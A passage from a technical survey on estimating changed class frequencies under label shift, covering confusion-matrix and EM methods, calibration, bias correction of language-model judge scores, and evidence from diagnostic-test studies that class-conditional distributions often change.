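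The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. Dividing by it magnifies sampling error. Among 1,000 patients, a positive share of 18% has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, which becomes 1.5 points for the prevalence estimate. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, J would be 0.2, and the standard error would be almost 8 points on a prevalence of 10%. The formula can also give impossible answers. If 5% of results happened to be positive on the test with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, the estimated prevalence would be −6%.

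Lipton and colleagues applied the method to modern classifiers in 2018 and learned of the epidemiological work only after submitting their paper. In their pneumonia example, a classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients were ill, flags 5% of patients in January. They do not give its error rates, but if, for illustration, it flags 60% of patients with pneumonia and 0.04% of the others, it would flag about 0.1% of patients in August, close to the true rate. For January, the formula then gives (5 − 0.04)/(60 − 0.04), or about 8.3% ill, which is consistent with their suspicion that the true figure was above 5%.

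The estimate depends heavily on the classifier's 60% true positive rate, which is hard to measure when the disease is rare. A held-out set of 10,000 August patients would include only about 10 with pneumonia. If the classifier flagged 6 of them, a 95% confidence interval for the true positive rate would run from 26% to 88%, and the January estimate could range from about 6% to 19%.

For more than two classes, Lipton and colleagues write one equation for each predicted label ŷ:

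q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y)

They prove that p(ŷ|y) stays the same under target shift, as does the distribution of any other summary of the input given y. With k classes, this gives k equations in k unknowns, which have one solution if the confusion matrix is invertible. Equivalently, we can replace p(ŷ|y) with the joint frequencies p(ŷ, y) and solve for the class weights w(y).

In the clinic example, colds, pneumonia and flu went from 60%, 20% and 20% of patients to 36%, 24% and 40%. If the clinic's classifier gives 80% of each class the right label and 10% each of the two wrong ones, each predicted share is 0.1 + 0.7 × the true share. The new predicted shares would be 35.2%, 26.8% and 38%. Subtracting 0.1 from each and dividing by 0.7 recovers the true shares.

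The classifier can be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as the confusion matrix is invertible. Lipton and colleagues call their method Black Box Shift Estimation for this reason. They also prove that, under the same conditions, the class frequencies have changed if and only if the frequencies of the predicted labels have. One can therefore test for a shift by comparing predictions before and after, rather than the images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this test did nearly as well as one given the true labels.

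"Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors" proves a bound on the squared error of the estimated weights. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion as the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples grow, and it increases with the number of classes and the severity of the shift. It is also inversely proportional to σ², where σ measures how far the table of joint frequencies is from being non-invertible. If the classifier cannot distinguish two classes at all, σ is zero. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is only the frequency of the rarest class, which is 0.001 in the pneumonia example. The theorem would then require more than a billion labelled X-rays to guarantee anything, so it is more useful for showing what affects the error than for estimating how much data a hospital needs.

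*Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* reduced the noise in the estimated weights by adding a penalty that pulls them towards 1. The penalty also biases the estimates somewhat towards finding no shift.

### Expectation maximisation

A predicted label treats a patient with a 51% chance of pneumonia the same as one with a 99% chance. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a method that uses the probabilities themselves. It is an application of expectation maximisation (EM), a general procedure for estimating quantities when part of the data is missing, as the labels are here. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, give the steps:

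1. Take the training class frequencies as the first guess.
2. Correct every new input's posterior as if the guess were the true class prior.
3. Average the corrected posteriors over all the new inputs, and use the result as the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

For the 0.9/0.9 test with a training prevalence of 50% and 18% positive results, the procedure runs as follows.

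| Round | Prevalence assumed | Chance of illness after a positive | Chance of illness after a negative | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 10% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 74.4% | 3.5% | 16.2% |
| 3 | 16.2% | 63.6% | 2.1% | 13.2% |
| 4 | 13.2% | 57.7% | 1.7% | 11.7% |
| Limit | 10% | 50% | 1.2% | 10% |

The first round gives 24.4%, the same estimate a clinic would get by averaging its old posteriors. Each later round uses more accurate posteriors, and after about ten rounds the estimate is within 0.1 percentage points of 10%.

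The procedure looks for the class frequencies that make the observed inputs most likely. That means maximising the average, over the new inputs, of

log Σ w(y) p(y|x)

The sum inside the logarithm is the factor by which the class weights w(y) multiply the frequency of input x. The training frequency p(x) does not depend on the guess, so it drops out, and the method does not need a model of p(x|y). Each round takes a number of steps proportional to the number of inputs times the number of classes, however large the images are. Alexandari and colleagues prove that this function is concave, so the procedure cannot get stuck at a merely local maximum, and any standard optimiser will also work. The estimate also cannot be negative. With 5% positive results, for which the Rogan–Gladen formula gave −6%, EM would approach zero.

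### A prior over the prior, and labels that are numbers

Both methods return a single estimate. In his 2009 chapter on dataset shift, Storkey instead gave the new class frequencies a prior distribution and updated it using the unlabelled inputs. Suppose 18 of 100 patients test positive on the 0.9/0.9 test and we start by considering every prevalence equally likely. The updated distribution is centred near 10%, with a 95% interval from roughly 2% to 21%. A clinic that knew the disease had never affected more than 15% of its patients could include that in the prior and get a narrower interval.

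Lipton and colleagues object that Storkey's approach requires an explicit model of p(x|y), which may not be feasible for images. Applying the same idea to a classifier's outputs avoids the need for such a model. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) starts from a neural network's class probabilities and uses a Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior for proportions, to estimate the class frequencies as new data arrive.

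*Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) instead used kernel mean matching. A kernel maps each input to a list of features, possibly an infinite one, and for a suitable kernel the average of those features determines the whole distribution. Researchers had already used this for covariate shift, weighting each training input so that the weighted average of the features matched their average in deployment. For target shift, all training examples with the same label must have the same weight. Lipton and colleagues say that such kernel methods scale poorly to large datasets and do badly on high-dimensional inputs.

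Kernel matching also works when the label is a number, such as blood pressure. In that case there is no finite confusion matrix, and w(y) is a curve instead of a list. Identifiability similarly requires every change in the distribution of labels to change the distribution of inputs.

This condition can be hard to satisfy in practice. Suppose the label lies between 0 and 2 and the input is the label plus uniform noise between 0 and 0.5. The frequency of an input then depends on the average frequency of the labels in the 0.5 below it. If the labels start to cluster in a pattern that repeats every 0.5, the average for each input between 0.5 and 2 covers one full repetition, so these inputs are exactly as common as before. Only inputs near the ends change in frequency. Broad changes in the label distribution are much easier to recover than fine detail, which is why methods for numerical labels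 usually assume that w(y) is smooth.

### Why calibration matters

By 2019, the confusion-matrix methods seemed to have overtaken EM. EM needs probabilities that are calibrated for the training population, and neural networks are often overconfident. The confusion-matrix methods work even when the classifier is uncalibrated.

Suppose a model for the 0.9/0.9 test assigns a 95% chance of illness after a positive result and 5% after a negative one, when the true training figures are 90% and 10%. EM then works as if the test had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. With 18% positive results, it estimates prevalence as (0.18 + 0.95 − 1)/0.9, or 14.4%, instead of the true 10%. If prevalence had stayed at 50%, the estimate would have been correct. Garg and colleagues show that the error in a similar two-class case is proportional both to the size of the shift and to the miscalibration.

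A bias towards one class is worse, because it can look like a shift. If the model instead gives twice the correct odds of illness after every test result, EM estimates a prevalence of 61% when the true figure is still 50%. The confusion-matrix method estimates prevalence correctly in both examples, because it uses only the test results and how often they occur in each class.

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's logits by one number fitted on held-out data. This cannot remove a bias towards a particular class, so Alexandari and colleagues also added a fitted constant to each class's logit. They call the combined method bias-corrected temperature scaling. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with ten trials on each of ten trained networks. For each trial, they drew new class frequencies at random, usually with a few of the ten classes dominating,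 and resampled the test images to match. The table gives the median squared error in the weights with 8,000 held-out and 8,000 test images.

| Calibration | EM | Confusion matrix, using average probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00795 | 0.00092 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.00693 | 0.00091 |
| Temperature scaling with class constants | 0.00022 | 0.00104 |

Without calibration, EM's error was almost nine times that of the confusion-matrix method. Temperature scaling hardly helped. With the class constants, EM's error fell by a factor of 36, to about a fifth of that of the confusion-matrix method.

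The difference mattered less for the final predictions. Correcting the posteriors with EM's estimates raised accuracy by 5.3 points without calibration and by about 5.8 points with the class constants. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the regularised confusion-matrix method was slightly more accurate than EM under mild shifts with 10,000 images, even after the same calibration. On photographs of retinas, when there were few held-out examples, EM sometimes performed best without any calibration.

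Alexandari and colleagues also changed how the training prior that EM needs is computed. They averaged the network's predictions on held-out data instead of counting the labels. They prove that, with unlimited data and no shift, EM correctly estimates no shift only if the prior is computed this way. In the example with doubled odds, the average prediction is 56%. With that as the prior, EM also returns 56%, so the estimated weights are correctly 1. But *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* reports that counting labels gave better results in its experiments, particularly for uncalibrated networks, so the better choice in practice seems to depend on the setting.

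Garg and colleagues explained why EM does so well with calibrated probabilities by proving that it converges to the correct class frequencies if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix, computed from its predicted probabilities, is invertible. Calibration here means that among inputs given the same full list of class probabilities, the classes occur with those frequencies.

They also point out that building a confusion matrix is a kind of calibration. If 70% of held-out images labelled "cat" are cats, we can give every image with that label a 70% chance of being a cat. These probabilities are calibrated but coarse, because all images with the same label get the same class probabilities. When Garg and colleagues maximised the likelihood using these coarse probabilities, the results were about the same as with the confusion-matrix method. With finer calibration, the squared error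 was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. The advantage therefore came from keeping more information about each input, rather than from maximising a likelihood instead of solving linear equations.

The size of the shift affects how much precision is lost by estimating class frequencies from predicted labels instead of exact posteriors. This can be calculated for the two bell curves from the synthetic experiments, which are centred at −1 and 1 and each have a variance of 1. If the classes are equally common, the estimate from predicted labels has about 1.2 times the variance of the estimate from exact posteriors. If one class makes up only 1% of the inputs, it has more than four times the variance, because most of the inputs labelled as the rare class are false positives, and the few extreme inputs that almost certainly belong to it are much more informative than the rest.

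### Estimators in 2025 and 2026

Estimating the new class frequencies is also studied under the name quantification, and *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (Chow, 2022) treats label shift estimation and quantification as the same problem. Chow's estimator has the smallest possible variance in large samples within a broad family that includes both the confusion-matrix and maximum likelihood methods. In experiments, its advantage was largest when there were far more unlabelled examples than labelled ones.

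More recent methods compensate for small samples with extra assumptions. With 100 classes and 5,000 held-out images, each column of the confusion matrix is estimated from about 50 examples. Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, treats both the matrix and the new class frequencies as uncertain. The method links similar classes, such as cars and buses, using a language model's representation of their names or, for digits, average image features. Its prior assigns higher probability to similar frequencies and similar patterns of error for linked classes. Like Storkey's approach, it produces a range of plausible frequencies.

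On CIFAR-100, the absolute errors in Kimura's estimated class frequencies add up to 0.22, compared with 0.71 for the best rival, and accuracy after correction is 78.3% compared with 73.4%. The comparison with EM is unreliable. EM's reported total error is 2.10, but two lists of frequencies that each add up to 1 cannot differ by more than 2 in total. Kimura also lists EM and maximum likelihood as separate rivals with very different errors, even though they maximise the same function. The assumption about similar classes could mislead in a small sample, because an outbreak of flu need not come with more of the illnesses that resemble it. Kimura proves that the bias from a wrong set of links disappears as the data grow.

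*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) introduces a simpler method called LEIP. It first counts the predicted labels of the inputs the classifier is most confident about. It then goes through the others in order of confidence, corrects each posterior using the class frequencies counted so far, and adds the most likely label to the count. On CIFAR-10 with severe shifts, 2,500 held-out images and bias-corrected calibration, LEIP's squared error was 0.0021, compared with 0.0032 for EM and 0.0047 for the regularised confusion-matrix method. Without calibration, the confusion-matrix method had the lowest error, at 0.0053, compared with 0.0126 for LEIP and 0.0141 for EM.

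LEIP relies on the classifier being right about nearly all the inputs it is confident about. On the 0.9/0.9 test it would return about 18% instead of the true 10%, because at a prevalence of 18% a person who tests positive is still more likely to be ill than healthy, so the count never changes. Its good results on digits and small photographs may not carry over to diseases with overlapping symptoms. All of these image experiments create the shift by resampling images by class, which guarantees that target shift holds.

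### Correcting language models that grade answers

The 1978 formula is now also used to evaluate language models. Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers often have one language model judge whether another's answers are correct, and they report the share it accepts. In the formula, the judge corresponds to the diagnostic test and the true share of correct answers to the prevalence.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. This judge overstates a model's accuracy if the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it if the true accuracy is higher. A model that is right 50% of the time would score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%, so a 40-point gap would shrink to 24 points. Lee and colleagues estimate the judge's two rates from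 answers that people have also graded, then correct the score with the Rogan–Gladen formula. Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in those rates as well as in the score.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula, which fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes a judge that does better than guessing. Even with such a judge, epidemiologists had found by 2003 that a corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the raw one, because dividing by a small J adds so much noise.

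A popular alternative, prediction-powered inference, takes the accuracy in the human-graded set and adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's average scores on the new and human-graded answers. It is often more precise if both sets come from the same population, but Lee and colleagues point out that it can be biased under target shift. Suppose the judge is the 0.9/0.9 test, half of the human-graded answers are correct, and the judge accepts 18% of the new ones. With plenty of data, the multiple that minimises the variance is 0.8, and the estimate is 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.18 − 0.5), or 24.4%. Averaging the old posteriors gives the same wrong answer, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct one, 10%.

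That formula requires the judge's error rates to depend only on whether an answer is correct. By Lipton and colleagues' lemma, this holds if correct answers in the new set have the same distribution as correct answers in the human-graded set, and likewise for wrong ones. Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model requires different models to make mistakes that are equally easy to spot.

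Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, checked this using questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark. Gemma 4 31B judged answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics, the judge's J was 0.64 for Gemma's answers and 0.67 for Qwen's, a difference that could easily be chance. In biology, J was 0.18 and 0.53, a gap with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.51. The biology gap was almost as wide with a second judge, Mistral Large. In one comparison that reused a single set of error rates, the corrected estimate ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing error rates between them, which requires some of the human grading that sharing is meant to avoid.

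## 1978 to 2026: does the distribution within each class really stay fixed?

The confusion-matrix method and EM both assume that the distribution of inputs within each class stays fixed. In Fiedler's experiments with language-model judges, this assumption failed for biology questions, where the judge's error rates differed between the two models' answers. Fiedler knew which answers were correct, but the assumption is much harder to check with unlabelled data alone.

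### What unlabelled data can rule out

Suppose doctors measured the 0.9/0.9 test in a population where 50% of people were ill, and 180 of 1,000 people in a new population test positive. Target shift and covariate shift both fit these results, but they imply very different rates of illness in the new population.

| | Target shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive result | 90 | 162 |
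| Ill, negative result | 10 | 82 |
| Healthy, positive result | 90 | 18 |
| Healthy, negative result | 810 | 738 |
| Prevalence | 10% | 24.4% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 66% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| Share of positives who are ill | 50% | 90% |

More unlabelled results would not help tell the two populations apart, because both produce positives at the same rate. Without any assumption about the shift, the true prevalence could be anything from 0% to 100%. Tasche therefore calls the estimation problem ill-posed.

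A few labels would be enough to choose between these two populations. If doctors checked whether 20 people with positive results were ill, we would expect them to find 10 ill under target shift and 18 under covariate shift. If we chose covariate shift whenever at least 15 were ill, we would be wrong about 2% of the time under target shift and about 1% of the time under covariate shift. The real change might also be neither of these two shifts.

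However, unlabelled data can sometimes rule out target shift. Under target shift, the share of positive results is 0.1 + 0.8 × prevalence, so it must lie between 10% and 90%. If only 5% of a large population test positive, no mixture of the original ill and healthy groups fits, because even a completely healthy population would produce 10%. Either people within a class now respond differently to the test, or the original estimate of specificity was wrong. The sample must be large because five or fewer of 100 healthy people would test positive about 6% of the time by chance, whereas 50 or fewer of 1,000 would be extremely unlikely.

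This is a weak check, since any rate from 10% to 90% passes it. More detailed results allow a stronger one. Suppose a test can be positive, unclear or negative, with rates of 70%, 20% and 10% among ill people and 10%, 20% and 70% among healthy people. Under target shift, 20% of results should be unclear whatever the prevalence. If 30% are unclear in a large sample, target shift does not hold.

A result with m possible values gives m − 1 independent frequencies, and k classes have k − 1 unknown proportions. If the class-conditional distributions are linearly independent, m − k frequencies are left for checking the assumption. The confusion-matrix method leaves none, because a classifier's predicted label has as many possible values as there are classes. The only warning is then an impossible estimate, such as a negative prevalence.

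Covariate shift has no such check as long as every new input was also possible in training, because any new distribution of inputs combined with the old posteriors gives a valid population. For example, if 5% of results are positive, covariate shift implies a prevalence of 14%. Inputs that were impossible in training have no old posterior, so there is no prediction to test for them.

Tasche gives two ways to estimate the new class frequencies under covariate shift: average the old posteriors over the new inputs, or reweight the labelled training examples to match the new inputs. He suggests using the second to cross-check the first. For the 18% of positives, both give 24.4%. Comparing the two estimates can expose a badly fitted model, but their agreement is not evidence of covariate shift, because both calculations assume it.

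Whether each assumption holds can also depend on how much of the input we keep. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, shows that target shift still holds after any loss of information. If it holds for full X-rays, it also holds for a yes-or-no reading of them, so if no mixture of the class distributions fits the readings, target shift fails for the X-rays too. Covariate shift generally does not continue to hold when information is lost.

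In Tasche's example, the training inputs follow two bell curves with a variance of 1, centred at 0 for the negative class and 1.5 for the positive class, and 30% of cases are positive. The new inputs follow a single, slightly wider bell curve centred at 2.5. If covariate shift holds for the exact input, the new share of positives is about 76%. If we instead record only whether the input exceeds 0.75 and apply the old predictive values, we get 56%. The 24.4% in the table therefore requires covariate shift to hold for the test result itself, not just for the symptoms or measurements behind it. Target shift is impossible in this example because no mixture of the two original curves can average more than 1.5.

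### Tests for the type of shift

A test that detects a change in the data does not necessarily identify what changed. Lipton and colleagues compare predicted labels before and after, and interpret a difference as a change in class frequencies, which assumes target shift. According to *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026), a departure from the expected distribution indicates a new class prior if p(x|y) is fixed, but a new posterior if p(x) is fixed instead.

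In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) try to identify the type of shift from unlabelled medical images. They first look for any difference between the new images and a labelled reference set, using both the classifier's outputs and features from a second network trained without labels. If they find one, they estimate the new class frequencies as if target shift held, resample the reference set to match, and compare the features again. If the difference is no longer significant, they attribute it to the change in class frequencies alone. Otherwise, they conclude that the images have changed in some other way.

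This is a practical version of the mixture check, and it has the same weakness. A new scanner could change the images in a way that resembles a change in prevalence, and the procedure would then wrongly adjust for prevalence. A non-significant difference is also weak evidence when the new sample has only 100 images, the smallest size the team used for X-rays. A poor estimate of prevalence could also leave a difference even if target shift holds. The team calls any remaining difference covariate shift, but the procedure does not show that the posterior has stayed the same.

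Roschewitz and colleagues found that comparing the classifier's outputs was better for detecting changes in prevalence, while comparing image features was usually better for detecting changes in scanners or patients. With 250 new mammogram exams, comparing outputs detected 25% of scanner changes, while comparing features from any of the trained networks detected at least 80%. On chest X-rays, comparing outputs detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women.

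A change in the images does not harm estimates of class frequencies if the classifier's outputs keep the same distribution within each class. This is a weaker requirement than target shift, which holds the distribution of the images themselves fixed within each class. A hospital that rejects the target shift assumption because of a new scanner may still be able to use the confusion-matrix method, but it needs some labeled images from the new scanner to check whether the outputs meet the weaker requirement.

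With labels from both populations, we can test p(x|y) directly. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, measure each kind of change by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing changed. The divergence between the joint distributions splits in two ways:

total change = change in p(y) + change in p(x|y) = change in p(x) + change in p(y|x)

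The two conditional terms are averages over the new population. For the two populations that each produce 18% positive results, the formula gives these divergences from the original population, using natural logarithms.

| | Target shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Class prior, p(y) | 0.368 | 0.138 |
| Inputs within each class, p(x\|y) | 0 | 0.084 |
| Input marginal, p(x) | 0.222 | 0.222 |
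| Posterior, p(y\|x) | 0.146 | 0 |
| Total | 0.368 | 0.222 |

As the first column shows, a changed posterior is consistent with target shift. When the prevalence of pneumonia changes, a hospital can find that its pneumonia probabilities have become too low, or that positive results are less reliable than before. A change within one class, such as a lower detection rate among patients with confirmed pneumonia, would be evidence against target shift.

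To estimate these divergences, Maia Polo and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish old examples from new ones and convert its probabilities into density ratios. They then test p(x|y) by shuffling the "old" and "new" tags among examples of the same class. If pneumonia patients look the same in both periods, shuffling their tags should leave the divergences about the same. For a label with a limited number of classes, this procedure keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level.

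Their test of p(y|x) has a weaker guarantee. It replaces the new labels with random draws from a fitted model of the posterior, so a poor model can cause extra false alarms. Rejecting target shift with this method is therefore easier to justify than rejecting covariate shift. Neither test can establish that its assumption is true. With few labels, either test may miss a large change, and with many, it may detect one too small to matter, so the size of the divergence is useful as well as the p-value.

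### The spectrum effect

Doctors have had labelled evidence on this question for decades, because studies of diagnostic tests normally check each result against a separate diagnosis. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein identified two reasons why so many tests had seemed promising at first and then proved useless. Some studies included too narrow a range of ill or healthy people, and some did not keep the interpretation of the test independent of the final diagnosis. Their examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection.

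The first problem is now called the spectrum effect. A study that recruits obviously ill patients and obviously healthy volunteers leaves out the people who are hardest to classify. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that case-control studies often do this. Sampling by diagnosis preserves p(x|y) if each person's chance of selection depends only on the diagnosis, but here that chance also depends on how clear the diagnosis is.

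*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains how the effect can arise even in a well-designed study. Many diseases are defined by a cutoff on a continuous scale. Diabetes, for example, can be defined as a true fasting glucose of at least 7.0 mmol/L. An imperfect measurement misclassifies people near 7 far more often than people at 4 or 12. If everyone's glucose rises, more people have diabetes, but a typical person with diabetes is also further above the cutoff, and a typical person without it is closer to the cutoff. Sensitivity therefore rises and specificity falls.

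In their simulations, moving the average while keeping the cutoff fixed changed sensitivity and specificity by about 30% and likelihood ratios by a factor of 10. The shape of the distribution also mattered. At a prevalence of 20%, sensitivity and specificity were 85% and 95% when the population formed a single bell curve, but 98% and 99% when it formed two separate groups. Usher-Smith and colleagues also cite an exercise test for coronary disease whose positive likelihood ratio was 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure. The test's overall performance will therefore change if the mix of blood pressures within each class changes, which is an example of Webb and Ting's subclass problem.

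Small changes of this kind can make an estimate badly wrong. Suppose a hospital measures a test's sensitivity and specificity as 90%, and family doctors then use the test on patients of whom 10% are ill. Their ill patients have milder disease than the hospital's, so sensitivity is 75%, and their healthy patients have fewer other complaints, so specificity is 95%. The test is positive for 12% of patients. With the hospital's rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a prevalence of (0.12 − 0.1)/0.8 = 2.5%, a quarter of the true figure. If a doctor used this estimate to correct the posterior, a patient with a positive result would appear to have a 19% chance of being ill, when the true chance is 62.5%. The hospital's rates allow any positive rate from 10% to 90%, so the observed 12% would not reveal the error.

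A follow-up study could reveal the problem. Under target shift, the log-odds of illness given a test result should change by the same amount for every result. Here, compared with a hospital where half the patients are ill, they are 1.7 lower for a positive result and 1.3 lower for a negative one. Unequal changes rule out target shift, but equal changes would not prove it, since the inputs might have changed in the same way in both classes.

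### Prevalence and test accuracy across thousands of studies

Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, each combining studies of the same test. In about a third of the meta-analyses, sensitivity or specificity was significantly associated with prevalence. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra point of prevalence. Some differences were much larger. For CT scans for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% as prevalence rose from 25% to 82%, while specificity fell from 97% to 58%.

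Researchers later made a similar comparison with 6,909 studies from 92 Cochrane reviews. They left out case-control studies, whose designers choose the prevalence, and divided the studies in each meta-analysis into four groups by prevalence. The odds that a test detected a true case were 1.47 times as high in the highest group as in the lowest (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 1.58). The odds that it correctly cleared a healthy person were 0.47 times as high (0.44 to 0.51). At these ratios, a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% in the lowest group would have a sensitivity of about 93% and a specificity of about 81% in the highest group.

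Under target shift, there would be no association in either case. Chance makes individual estimates vary, but would not move thousands of them in the same direction. This is good evidence that p(x|y) often differs between clinical settings with different prevalence.

The reason is less clear. A higher prevalence does not itself make a test more sensitive, and the researchers do not claim that it does. More likely, something else changes both the prevalence and the test's accuracy. Specialists see more advanced disease than family doctors, and their patients without the disease often have similar conditions that can cause false positives. Doctors who expect more disease may also interpret a doubtful scan as positive more often, which would raise sensitivity and lower specificity. In that case the scans within each class might be unchanged and only the doctors' cutoff would differ, which would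 not happen with a fixed computer model.

Errors in the final diagnosis can produce the same pattern. Suppose the 0.9/0.9 test works equally well everywhere, but doctors check it against a reference test that is wrong for 5% of ill people and 5% of healthy people, independently of the first test. At 50% prevalence, the first test's apparent sensitivity and specificity are both 86%. At 10% prevalence, its apparent sensitivity falls to 64% and its apparent specificity rises to 90%. Target shift holds for the true disease but not for the recorded diagnosis, so a model trained on recorded diagnoses would still be affected.

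These studies also took place in different clinics, with different patients and sometimes different cutoffs, so they are better evidence about moving a test from a hospital to a family practice than about using it in one hospital from August to January. The meta-analyses cannot show whether a winter outbreak would leave the typical case unchanged or bring in more patients with mild illness.

### Estimators under the wrong shift

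González and colleagues tested how much these failures affect methods that estimate class frequencies. They used Amazon reviews of books and electronics, and counted those with high star ratings as positive. They trained each method on 5,000 reviews and then used it to estimate the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| | Counting predicted labels | Averaging posteriors | Confusion matrix | EM |
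|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive share changes by 50 points, target shift holds | 16.7 | 16.0 | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Trained on electronics, tested on books, 50% positive in both | 10.7 | 6.5 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| Trained on books, tested on electronics, 50% positive in both | 7.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 11.5 |

EM was easily the best of these four when target shift held, and the worst when the product category changed instead. In the second row, the share of positive reviews had not changed, but EM's estimate of it was wrong by 20 points on average. People use different words to praise a novel and a pair of headphones, and EM adjusted its estimate of the share to account for the new words. Averaging the old posteriors worked better because it did not correct for a new class prior.

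González and colleagues also changed the product mix and the share of positive reviews together. They changed the share of positives by sampling at random within each class and category, which generally changes the posterior, although they call this mixed covariate shift and say that the posterior stays fixed. When the product mix stays the same, their procedure produces ordinary target shift. In one such case, with 50% positives in training and 75% in the test samples, EM's error was 1.5 points, compared with 9.8 for averaging posteriors. EM's good results in this part of the study were therefore partly obtained under target shift, which makes them weaker evidence of robustness than the name "mixed covariate shift" suggests.

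In another experiment, the team changed only the number of positive reviews in one category. The methods that correct for target shift were less accurate than when the whole class changed evenly. The two uncorrected methods improved slightly, but only because two errors happened to partly cancel. When positive book reviews became rare, these methods overestimated the share of positives, but the remaining positive reviews were mostly of electronics, which the classifier more often mistook for negative ones. González and colleagues expect similar changes in plankton surveys, where ecologists group many species into a few classes and a single species may multiply. If the ecologists labelled each species separately, the change could be target shift again.

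The last experiment changed the meaning of "positive". Each star rating made up a fifth of the reviews. If training counts everything above one star as positive, 80% of reviews are positive, but if deployment counts only five stars, 20% are. The reviews have the same distribution in both cases, so even a perfect test of unlabelled inputs would find no change, and an estimator that relies on those inputs would still estimate that about 80% are positive.

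### Artificial and natural shifts

The first row of the table comes from the usual way of testing these estimators, which González and colleagues call the artificial prevalence protocol. Researchers take a labelled dataset and discard members of some classes until they reach the class frequencies they want. Because they discard at random within each class, p(x|y) stays fixed by construction. Lipton and colleagues' protocols do the same with more than two classes, for example by removing much of one class or drawing a new set of class frequencies at random.

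Such a benchmark can show which estimator is most precise when target shift holds, but not how often target shift holds, and it may favour the methods that depend most on that assumption. Even the scanner changes in Roschewitz and colleagues' study are partly artificial. The images come from real scanners, but the researchers chose how many to take from each.

The alternative is to divide dated examples into consecutive periods and let the class frequencies change naturally. González and colleagues give three reasons why few researchers do this. Suitable datasets are rare and expensive to create, they often contain too few periods for firm conclusions, and the class frequencies may hardly change. If the frequencies hardly change, an estimator that always returns the training frequencies will look good.

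Some indirect evidence comes from natural shifts outside medicine. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, argue that class frequencies and inputs often change together. They give the example of a company whose customers start leaving at a higher rate in some states and a lower rate in others. Within each state, the customers who leave may behave as before, but as a group they now come from a different mix of states, so p(x|y) has changed.

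Chen and colleagues' method allows a few inputs to change along with the label. On real datasets with natural shifts, it reduced the error in predicting a model's performance on new data by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. This suggests that assuming pure target shift or pure covariate shift made the predictions less accurate on at least some of those datasets. But the result is only indirect evidence about whether p(x|y) changed. A direct test would require labeling enough of the new data to compare each class with its earlier members.

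## 2013 to 2026: weaker assumptions for when the class-conditionals also move

If pneumonia patients at a new hospital look different from those at the old one, target shift does not hold, but the difference may be simple. For example, a new scanner may brighten every image, or the patients may differ only because they are older. Since 2013, researchers have proposed several assumptions that allow limited changes in p(x|y). Each includes target shift as a special case but needs more structure, more data or some labels from the new population. In the table, z stands for a few of the inputs, such as age.

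| Assumption | What it holds fixed | When it reduces to target shift | Do unlabelled inputs determine the class frequencies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized target shift | The shape of p(x\|y), which can move and stretch | Nothing moves or stretches | Only if no class can take the place of others |
| Generalized label shift | p(g(x)\|y) for some representation g | g(x) = x | Yes, if g is known and separates the classes |
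| Factorizable joint shift | q(x,y)/p(x,y) = u(x)v(y) | u is constant | No |
| General conditional shift | q(x\|y)/p(x\|y) = h(x), the same for every class | h(x) = 1 | Yes, if the class-conditionals are linearly independent |
| Sparse joint shift | p(x\|y,z) for a few unknown inputs z | z is empty | Yes, if the other inputs separate the classes well enough |
| Conditional probability shift | p(x\|y,z) for chosen inputs z | z is empty | Yes, if the classes are distinguishable at each z |

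### Classes that move and stretch

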